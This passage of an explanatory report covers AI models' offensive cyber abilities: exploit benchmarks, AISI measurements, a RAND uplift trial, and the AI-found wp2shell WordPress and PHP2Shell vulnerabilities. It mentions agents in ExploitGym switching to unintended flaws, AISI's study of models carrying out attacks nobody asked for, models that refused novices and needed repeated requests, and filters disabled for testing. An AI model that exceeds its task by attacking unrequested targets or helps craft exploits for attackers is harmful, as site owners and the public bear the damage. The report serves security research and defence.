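Attackers can exploit many web vulnerabilities with just a well-chosen request. Memory-management flaws in C and C++ programs are usually harder to exploit, because the attacker has to control what the program does after triggering the flaw. The PHP interpreter is written in C, so it can have such flaws, though WordPress plugins normally can't.

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives the source code and a description of the vulnerability, and has to write an input that triggers it. When the benchmark was released, the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 920 vulnerabilities that an agent has to find, trigger and then patch.

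*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can start with an input that triggers a flaw, which may only crash the program, and use the flaw to run code it shouldn't be able to run. The agent receives the input, a description of the flaw, the source code and build instructions. To prove success, it must retrieve a secret that is otherwise out of reach. A second AI system then checks that the agent used the intended flaw.

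The 898 tasks involve ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel, but no web applications. For the main tests, the researchers set a two-hour limit and turned off standard defences, such as randomising where a program keeps its code and data in memory. They then turned the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Exploited with defences off, out of 898 | Still exploited with defences on |
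|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

*Results from Wang and colleagues. The last column adds up their figures for the three kinds of software.*

The two strongest models were far ahead of the others, but the standard defences stopped most of their exploits. With the defences on, Mythos Preview had working exploits for 5% of all tasks. This may understate its ability, because some flaws may be impossible to exploit and the researchers ran only one main attempt at each. When they allowed six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

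GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in another 90 tasks, and Mythos Preview in another 69, but these didn't count as successes because the agents used a different flaw from the intended one. Sometimes an agent decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the official scores understate what these models can do. These uncounted results also show that a model that is good at exploiting known flaws may find unknown ones, as GPT-5.6 did in WordPress in July 2026.

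GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $35 per task, or about $260 per successful exploit when failures are included. Fang's team estimated $8.80 per exploit for GPT-4 on much easier targets.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests through programmes that give approved researchers access to models without the usual filters. When they restored OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of the runs before the agent could use a tool, and the agent made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. The team used only their ordinary prompt, so the result doesn't show how well the filters would resist someone trying to get around them.

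### The AI Security Institute's measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its short tasks cover skills including web exploitation, reverse engineering and cryptography. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI divides the tasks into four levels, from those for technical people with little security knowledge to those for experts with more than ten years' experience.

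No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the difference between the top two as within the margin of error. AISI's published averages combine web exploitation with other skills, so they don't show how much models improved at attacking websites.

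AISI also builds simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three.

The same post measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, judged by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that this estimate limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of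 a faster one.

The token limit can matter as much as the choice of model. Lyptus Research made its own estimate from 291 tasks and found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, The Decoder reports. An attacker with enough money could use more tokens than researchers allow in their tests.

The evidence for newer models comes from different tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026 consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but its attacks didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's September post about Astra examined how often the model carried out attacks that nobody had asked for, so it doesn't extend the earlier series of scores.

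### What the tests give a model, and what an attacker has

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Published description, web search, five attempts | Exploiting the described flaw |
| Teams of agents | User accounts where needed, no description, five attempts | Exploiting a flaw in the site |
| CVE-Bench | Site address, list of goals, description in one version, five attempts at launch | Any one of eight kinds of damage or access |
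| CyberGym | Source code and description | An input that triggers the flaw |
| ExploitGym | Source code, description, an input that triggers the flaw, a target that can be reset | Running forbidden code through the intended flaw |
| AISI's The Last Ones | Initial access to the network, up to 100 million tokens per run | Completing the 32 steps |

Attackers already have some of this. Anyone can download the source code of PHP, WordPress or a free plugin, and a published vulnerability comes with a description. Attackers can also compare the patched version with the old one to see what the developers changed. ExploitGym does not include the patch by default, so in this respect its task is harder than exploiting a known flaw in open-source software.

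An attacker usually won't have a ready-made input that triggers the flaw, a login to the administration pages or access to a company's internal network. The PHP source of custom websites, such as those built with coding assistants, is often private. Attackers also have to find servers that run the vulnerable version, whereas in a benchmark every target is known to be vulnerable.

Attackers can often make repeated attempts. For example, an attacker can install the same version of WordPress privately, try an exploit hundreds of times and use it on real sites only after it works. The best result from five attempts is then a better guide to the danger than the average. Repeated attempts are harder against a custom site, because the attacker has to experiment on the live server, and failed attempts may crash it or appear in its logs.

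The largest difference between these tests and real attacks is that nobody defends the test systems. In AISI's networks, no one watches for intruders, no security software blocks them, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms. A web application firewall might block an exploit that works in CVE-Bench. But many small websites are also unmonitored, so the tests may be fairly realistic for them.

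AISI also gives agents access to the open internet and switches off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. An attacker with an ordinary account can't switch them off.

### People with and without a model

None of these tests measures how much models help attackers, because none compares people who have a model with people who don't. No controlled study seems to have made that comparison for web exploitation.

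The closest test is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 157 people below expert level and gave half of them access to AI models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through exercises in network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

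The exercises formed three complete attacks. On the easiest, access to a model raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped, because a trial of this size could easily miss a substantial effect. Even if there were only two skill levels of equal size, each group would have had about 39 people, and an 18-point difference would have had a margin of error of up to about 22 points. Novices benefited most on the first questions, which suggests that the models helped more with getting started than with later steps. The models refused requests from half the participants with AI access, and 40% of those participants needed at least three follow-up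 requests.

The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained almost no security knowledge, and they intervened mainly when a process froze. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours and access to chatbots.

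The new test had no control group, and researchers rather than novices ran the agent. One model also started from progress that another had already made on a target. Still, almost none of the people in the trial could finish the harder attacks, while Claude Code finished them with very little help. It is reasonable to infer that a novice who can install Claude Code would gain a lot on tasks like these.

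Sperisen and colleagues say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon. But the targets in their tests were passive, and a novice attacking a real company would also have to choose a target and avoid being caught. The researchers call for tests with active defenders.

The training company Hack The Box ran a competition that compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 that didn't. The AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among the elite teams, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). There is no sign that Hack The Box assigned teams to use AI at random. The elite teams that used agents may have been stronger to begin with, so the comparison can't separate the effect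 of AI from that of skill.

RAND's trial is better evidence about novices because it used random assignment, although it tested chatbots and excluded experts. No one has measured how much current agents speed up a skilled attacker who wants to exploit a vulnerability described in a new WordPress advisory.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Its developers can't monitor what people do with the downloaded copies, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. Once such a model can write a particular kind of exploit, the filters on commercial services no longer prevent attackers from getting one.

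AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

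The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Price could matter as much as the model's skill to someone who wants to try an exploit many times.

The estimate is based on two open-weight models. AISI considers the evidence from its simulated networks weaker because it has fewer of them. AISI didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

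AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match them between August and November 2026. Kimi K3's developer planned to release it as an open-weight model at the end of July. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. It helped with exploit development without refusing.

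Open-weight models could threaten unpatched websites without matching Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but it was one of two models that completed RAND's exercises for less than $20. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so it may be able to do much of the same work, including exploiting simple, published web flaws. It would probably fail more often on attacks that require many steps, where AISI found a larger gap.

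## The WordPress vulnerability found with GPT-5.6 in July 2026

Every target in the benchmarks had a flaw that the researchers already knew about. In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the source code of WordPress without knowing whether there was a flaw to find. WordPress is a PHP program that runs more websites than any other content management system. The model found two flaws that together let an anonymous visitor run code on a default installation. Kues reported them to WordPress, which released a patch on 17 July, and Searchlight named the attack wp2shell.

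Most WordPress vulnerabilities are in plugins, which only some sites install, but these were in the core program. *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), by Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, calls the attack the first of its kind against the core in nearly a decade. But Matt Mullenweg, a co-founder of WordPress, recalls one from about five years ago in *Important Security Update* (2026), on ma.tt.

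### Two flaws and the work of joining them

CVE-2026-63030 is in a feature that lets programs bundle several requests to WordPress into one. WordPress checks all the bundled requests before carrying them out, but a malformed request could put the two steps out of sync. WordPress would then check a request by the rules for one operation and carry it out as another.

CVE-2026-60137 is an SQL injection vulnerability in the code that looks up posts. WordPress cleaned one search setting if it arrived as a list, but not if it arrived as a single value. An earlier check normally rejected single values from visitors, but CVE-2026-63030 let them bypass it.

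Rapid7 notes that neither flaw alone lets an anonymous visitor run code. When Kues combined them, he could at first only read the database. WordPress stores passwords and reset tokens as hashes, so an intruder who copies them can't log in unless a password is weak enough to guess.

The model therefore had to find a way to go from reading data to gaining administrator access. It combined several distant parts of WordPress, including the handling of embedded content and the saved drafts of design changes, according to CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks*. This created a new administrator account, which an attacker could use to install a plugin containing any PHP code.

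The training company PentesterLab (2026) points out that a researcher could easily have stopped after the first flaw, which was already worth reporting. It doesn't think any of the later steps were necessarily impossible for a person, but says connecting them takes extraordinary persistence and knowledge of WordPress's internals.

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, says the attack leads to code execution only on sites without a persistent object cache (The Hacker News, *WordPress wp2shell Exploitation Grows as Public Exploit Fuels Mass Scanning*, 2026). Such a cache is an optional component that keeps database results in memory between requests. A default installation doesn't have one, which is consistent with Kues's statement in *wp2shell* (2026) that the attack has no preconditions on a default site.

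### What Kues contributed

Kues describes his method in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). He had read that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture, and that OpenAI had published the prompt. He thought the same instructions might work for security research. The instructions were to run several agents at once, keep them on different approaches, have them check each other's findings, and continue after the first attempts failed.

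He then adapted the prompt and prepared the code to prevent several problems he had seen with earlier models:

- Models often look for hints in a project's change history or on the internet. Kues deleted the history and told the model not to compare versions.
- Models sometimes assume unlikely settings or conditions that an attacker couldn't create. He required an attack that would work on a typical live site.
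- Models tend to look up an unfamiliar function instead of reading its code. He gave the model a folder for the source code of PHP, the database and other software that WordPress depends on.

Kues allowed up to four agents and asked for at least six hours of work. When the model reported an SQL injection that needed no login, he didn't quite believe it, so he installed a fresh copy of WordPress on a remote server and asked the model to get the administrator's email address. It did so within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to code execution, and about four hours later the model had a working attack. He spent the next day working out what it had done and writing a report for WordPress.

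Mark Maunder, Wordfence's chief technology officer, gives much of the credit to the reused prompt, arguing in Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) that the breakthrough came from prompt engineering as well as a powerful model. Kues considers GPT-5.6 a significant step up from GPT-5.5 in security research. Separating the two effects would require testing GPT-5.5 with the reused prompt and GPT-5.6 with a plain one, and nobody seems to have published such a test.

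Prompt injection played no part, because Kues was himself the model's user. He paid for his own subscription and openly asked for an attack. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol allows fairly broad use for security work, unlike Anthropic's Fable 5.

### The $25 exploit and the $500,000 price

The work took just over ten hours and used half of a week's allowance on a $200 subscription, which Kues converts to about $25. That figure is a share of the subscription fee, not what the computing cost OpenAI, and it leaves out Kues's own time, which would probably have cost his employer far more.

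Kues compares this with the $500,000 that exploit brokers, companies that buy and resell working attacks, would pay for code execution in WordPress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* gives the amount as "up to $500,000".

The $25 also covers only the successful run, not runs that find nothing. If one run in 100 succeeded, the average cost per exploit would be $2,500. Model fees would reach the brokers' price only if the success rate were as low as one in 20,000. Failed runs and an expert's wages therefore probably can't explain the whole difference.

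But brokers pay for an exploit's rarity rather than the cost of the work. They set their price when such attacks were extremely rare, and it would presumably fall if many people could produce them. Buyers also want the flaw to stay secret, but anyone else with the same model might find and report it.

An average over a whole project is a better guide to costs than one successful run. Researchers at TrendAI, a security company, used AI agents to search WordPress plugins and spent about $20 per vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*. Steven Yu, a TrendAI threat researcher, warned that the figure depends heavily on code quality and might not hold for other software. The more than one million WordPress plugins vary widely in quality. The core program has had far more scrutiny, so a typical serious flaw there should cost much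 more to find than one in a plugin, even though Kues's successful run cost about the same.

### Whether a researcher could have done it unaided

Kues says with "complete confidence" that no researcher could have found the flaws and completed the attack in ten hours without AI. He also doubts, though with less certainty, that someone who already knew the original flaw could have built the rest in that time.

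The stronger claim is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the same code to researchers without a model. Four agents working for ten hours could do up to 40 hours of work, and Kues says he needed much longer to understand the last part of the attack than the four hours the model took to write it. PentesterLab wonders whether a single person would have built the whole attack, and Infosecurity Magazine estimates that a person would have needed weeks or months. All three were judging the difficulty after they knew the answer.

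Searchlight also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells a service that checks customers' systems for newly discovered flaws. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), a post by its head of content and communications, advertises that customers learned of the WordPress flaw more than two days before the public. Other companies reproduced the attack and WordPress confirmed the flaws, so there is no doubt that the exploit works. Searchlight's interest doesn't make Kues's account false, but that account is the main evidence for the time, the cost and how much help the model needed.

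People also publish successes more often than failures, and few researchers would write about running the same model on a hundred other programs and finding nothing. *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, from the security consultancy TrustedSec, calls the research "legitimately impressive" but warns that another operator could run the same model on the same code and get nothing. According to TrustedSec, the main gain is that repeated attempts have become cheap.

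TrustedSec also argues that the flaw escaped notice in one of the most examined programs in the world, where it had been "the whole time", but this overstates how long people had missed it. *Unauthenticated SQL Injection in WordPress Core Fixed in 7.0.2* (Wolcott, 2026) reports that the error in handling bundled requests first appeared in WordPress 6.9. That version came out in December 2025, so researchers had about seven months to find the complete attack, rather than the two decades that TrustedSec's wording suggests.

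WordPress (2026) also credits a team of three researchers, who use the names TF1T, dtro and haongo, with separately reporting the SQL injection. It credits only Kues with the route to code execution. Other people were therefore already looking at part of the attack, and someone else might have completed it later.

Kues is also a specialist who knew what to ask for and could recognise an unrealistic answer. His experience is good evidence that the model saved an expert a lot of time on a very difficult task, but much weaker evidence of what a novice would have achieved with the same subscription.

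### Four days in July

Searchlight at first withheld the technical details so that site owners could update over the weekend. Attackers were faster than many of them:

- **17 July:** WordPress released the patch and forced automatic updates on affected sites. Its security team had already coordinated with hosting companies and content delivery networks, which blocked the attack before the updates went out. At 23:29 UTC, Wordfence recorded the first probing of the flaw, followed 13 minutes later by the first clear attempt at SQL injection. Patchstack, the security company where Wolcott works, also reported attempts that day.
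- **18 July:** Mass exploitation began, according to Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026).
- **20 July:** Searchlight published the full account after other people's exploits had appeared online.
- **21 July:** The US agency CISA added both flaws to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are using, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *WordPress security advisory (AV26-723)* (2026) records.

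Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that 25% of the organisations using WordPress in its data had a vulnerable server exposed to the internet when the flaws became public, and 10% did a day later. Several attackers broke into self-managed cloud servers and installed PHP programs that let them return and run commands. Wiz had not seen them steal data or move to other machines.

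Reports on the overall damage differ. A researcher at watchTowr, another security company, told The Hacker News that the effects were widespread across organisations of every size. The same article says attackers created more than 100 hidden administrator accounts. Wordfence blocked over 11 million attempts but didn't see the rise in compromised sites and requests for help that normally follows a serious flaw.

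The number of attempts is a poor measure of damage, because an attacker can send thousands of requests to sites that have already updated. Wordfence's comparison with earlier incidents is more informative, although its paying customers received a firewall rule on the day of the patch, so they were better protected than most. Both accounts could be accurate if the forced updates protected most sites and attackers broke into many of the rest.

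Kues estimated that there are more than 500 million WordPress installations, but this doesn't show how many were at risk, because attackers couldn't use the complete attack on older versions, which lacked the first flaw. Wordfence thinks the early discovery helped limit the damage, since the model found the flaw only two major releases after it appeared.

### How a patch gives away the flaw

An attacker can compare the old and patched versions of WordPress to learn where to look, and a new check usually reveals what the old code failed to check. WordPress 7.0.2 changed three files, so an attacker had only those to study, while Kues's model had to search the whole program.

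On the day of the release, Wolcott compared 7.0.1 with 7.0.2 and published an explanation of both flaws, although Searchlight was still withholding its own. Defenders need such explanations to write firewall rules and search their logs for attacks, but attackers can read them too.

The patch fixed the two flaws but did not show how the model got from reading the database to becoming an administrator. According to Wiz, most early public exploits only performed the SQL injection on default sites, and later ones achieved code execution. WatchTowr saw the same order in real attacks, where intruders first copied hashed passwords and began to run code once more details were public.

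Kues says that two other security companies, Calif and Hacktron, independently rebuilt the missing part and reproduced the complete attack during the weekend. This doesn't necessarily contradict his doubts about what a person could do with the original flaw, because the companies had more than ten hours and may have used models themselves.

AI probably helped some people turn the patch into an exploit. Ryan Dewhurst, founder of the threat-monitoring company KEVIntel, told The Hacker News that AI-assisted analysis made this "trivial" in his company's tests, once enough details were available. Tenable's *wp2shell (CVE-2026-63030, CVE-2026-60137)* (2026) reports that exploits appeared within hours and that people attribute this to AI tools. It cites Kues in support, but his remark was about discovering the flaws, not comparing the patched and unpatched versions.

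Attackers were comparing patched code with earlier versions to find flaws long before they had language models, and an expert may need only hours to reconstruct a simple flaw by hand. No comparable team did the same work without AI, so the time it saved here is unknown. By 30 October 2026, attackers were trying to exploit another newly patched WordPress flaw that allowed code execution without a login (Arghire, 2026, *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs*).

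### Finding a flaw and attacking sites that haven't updated

GPT-5.6's best-documented contribution was finding a zero-day for a researcher, who reported it. Attackers who targeted websites after 17 July were exploiting a known vulnerability. They had the patch, Wolcott's explanation and, soon, multiple public exploits. Dewhurst found that the requests in widespread scanning matched exploits already available online, so many attackers may not have needed a model.

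A model's help in writing the exploit would have mattered most in the first hours, before automatic updates finished and reliable code appeared online.

A model may still help an attacker who can already run PHP code on a server. Such an attacker usually has only the limited rights of the web server's account. Calif built a second attack that starts from this point and takes over the machine. Ryan A. (2026) writes in *The WordPress Chain Massacre* that this would normally take a skilled operator a few weeks, but that Calif did it in under an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The few weeks are his own estimate, and Calif did not test anyone without the agent.

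If a criminal had found the flaws first, no forced update or firewall rule would have been in place. Every exposed site running a recent version without the optional cache would have been vulnerable until somebody noticed the attacks. In a similar earlier case, Searchlight's researchers used AI to find several flaws in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, then learned that attackers had been exploiting one of them for two months.

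Defenders can run the same kind of search, and they can start before a new version is released. Wordfence says its AI system has found 202 vulnerabilities in WordPress software in about three months. But each patch lets attackers compare the old and new versions, so faster discovery protects sites that update promptly and may increase the danger to those that don't.

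## The PHP vulnerabilities disclosed in October 2026

The two vulnerabilities known as PHP2Shell, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, are in PHP itself, so they affected WordPress, Drupal, MediaWiki (the software behind Wikipedia) and custom-built sites. Updating those programs did not remove the flaws, whereas site owners could remove the July flaws by updating WordPress. Either PHP2Shell vulnerability can let a stranger run commands on a server without logging in. Both have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, and the problem goes back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

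### Requests that fail halfway

The first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, is in how PHP cleans up after running out of memory. PHP handles web requests in processes called workers. For each request, a worker builds up data in memory, runs the site's program and then cleans up. If it runs out of memory, PHP stops what it was doing and jumps straight to the clean-up. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that this can happen while PHP is still assembling a piece of data, such as a new entry in a list. The clean-up code then treats the unfinished data as complete and acts on whatever bytes it finds. An attacker who can influence those bytes may be able to make PHP run commands.

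The second flaw involves data that PHP has already discarded. A worker usually handles many requests in succession. After a failed request, PHP can release some memory but keep a record of where the data was. A later request to the same worker may then use that outdated record before PHP resets it, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026). By then, the memory may contain something an attacker put there. The flaws can also let an attacker read a worker's memory, which may hold passwords and API keys.

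The PHP project considers the risk highest on servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server (mod_php), because an attack can succeed before any of the site's own code runs. The evidence for other setups is weaker. On PHP-FPM, which runs PHP as a separate service, researchers had confirmed code execution through the second flaw but had no complete exploit for the first, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*. For two less common setups, FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed, researchers had only studied the source code.

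### Why PHP left a known flaw open

Quarkslab reviewed PHP's source code for two months in 2024. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source software, commissioned the audit. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that the budget limited the review to the most critical parts of the code. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, traces the first flaw's history to that year's audit.

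Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action at the time. But the foundation's statement, which Greig quotes, describes work on a fix that stalled and restarted over months. Developers feared that every possible fix would break existing sites, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many extensions maintained by other people. The security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The few developers who knew this part of PHP well also had other responsibilities, and nobody knew of a way to run code through the flaw.

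A fix was therefore sure to have drawbacks, and delaying it was defensible only as long as nobody could turn the flaw into an attack. The Vanguard's *AI made old PHP bugs exploitable* reports that Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, told WIRED the flaw went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one".

PHP's limited staff also contributed to the delay. According to Tom's Hardware, the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It has since hired more people to assess and fix vulnerabilities. The security team plans to decide by majority and to involve the foundation's leadership earlier in difficult cases, according to Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů*.

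### Calif, OpenAI and Wiz find the same flaws

OpenAI launched the Patch the Planet programme on 22 June 2026 with the security company Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes it as a way to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software using OpenAI's models and expert review. Security engineers review the models' findings first because maintainers already receive more reports than they can easily sort through.

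Calif, the company that had helped reproduce the WordPress attack in July, began auditing PHP under the programme on 30 July. OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* gives these dates from Calif's and Wiz's own chronologies:

- **1 August:** Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif, found several possible routes of attack.
- **11 August:** Calif reported the first flaw to PHP.
- **14 August:** Calif sent PHP a demonstration exploit, and PHP confirmed the next day that it worked.
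- **19 August:** Wiz independently found its first flaw, which it reported on 24 August.
- **21 August:** Calif sent PHP a second report.

Calif says it took over current versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without logging in.

Other accounts give different dates. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, writes that PHP received the first report on 1 August, while the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* says Austin first identified the vulnerability on 11 August. Both seem to have treated the discovery and the report as the same event. The foundation also gives 11 August as the date of the report, and says fixing the flaw then became its security staff's top priority.

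It is less clear who found the second flaw first. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) says Calif found one flaw and Wiz found both. But Calif's second report reached PHP three days before Wiz reported anything, which suggests Calif also found both.

### What the model did and what the researchers did

As in the WordPress case, prompt injection played no part. Austin found the flaw by using a model to review PHP's code. Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* reports that he was unsure at first whether the model had made a mistake. He had to check that the flaw was real and that an attacker could use it.

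Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says people also chose where the model should look. Calif says that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, and that it used only generally available models and no special tools (Constantin, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*).

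DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* appears to contradict the last point. It says that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol for the initial findings but an unreleased OpenAI model to exploit the flaws. A criminal with Austin's expertise could have built the same attack in August if generally available models were enough, but would have had a harder time if it took an unreleased model. The accounts would be compatible if Calif's statement referred only to finding the flaws, but neither makes this clear.

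Wiz gives the models more credit, saying they let one researcher do in a week what would have taken a large team months. It used Google's Gemini 4 Argon along with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own tool, Wiz Atlas. Google owns Wiz, so Wiz has a commercial interest in the claim.

Tom's Hardware points out that people failed to resolve the flaw in two years, while researchers using AI demonstrated an attack in two weeks. This comparison exaggerates the models' contribution, because Quarkslab had two months for a broad audit, and PHP's developers were trying to agree on a fix rather than write an exploit. These accounts include no case of exploit specialists working on the flaw for two weeks without AI and failing.

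The number of teams that succeeded is better evidence. OpenAI's researchers identified the first flaw on the day Calif reported it, Wiz followed about a week later, and Greig reports that Trail of Bits found the same vulnerabilities. The code had been in use since 2012, so several teams were unlikely to find the flaw within weeks of each other unless their tools had made the search much easier. The teams weren't all independent, though, because Calif, OpenAI and Trail of Bits took part in the same programme. Like Kues, the people using the models were experts.

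### How the embargo failed

The repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. During that time, everyone who knew about the flaws was supposed to keep them secret under an embargo. The PHP project gave the patch to Linux distributors and other suppliers in advance so that their users could update as soon as the flaws became public. It planned to release the patch publicly on 22 October.

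| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy servers records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers circulate online without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the patch a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 20 October, about 23:00 | Confidential advice on reducing the risk may have leaked |
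| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several exploits that day |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes packages containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |

*Times from Fastly's *Finding the Needles in a 250,000 Request Haystack*, which draws partly on the foundation's account, and from Amazon's statement as quoted by Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*.*

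Accounts also differ on whether a working exploit leaked. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* says one appeared online on 20 October. The foundation examined several supposed exploits that evening and found none that worked. The foundation says Calif's video, which kept circulating after Calif deleted it, revealed further details and helped others develop exploits faster.

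Chainguard's packages gave attackers a chance to compare the repaired program with the old one more than six hours before most users could get the patch. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's questions about this. The packages can't have started the scanning, because the first scanning tools that Fastly saw were already active when the packages came out.

None of these leaks explains the attempt on 17 October. Amazon says it doesn't know how the attacker obtained the exploit. Someone who knew about the flaws under the embargo may have passed on the details, or the attacker may have found a flaw independently, as Wiz did.

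The failed embargo disrupted even organisations that attackers did not breach. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline until they could install the patch. The UK shut down 32 government services, largely as a precaution, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed its economic data site.

OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage process for flaws that affect many products. Maintainers and researchers would first prepare and test a fix, then notify the organisations that need time to protect others. Governments would be told next, followed by a wider group of distributors and operators, and the public would receive guidance after the patch. OpenAI acknowledges that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and has asked for advice on how widely to share them. Even if nothing leaks, a longer embargo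 gives attackers more time to find the flaw with their own models.

### From attempted attacks to confirmed victims

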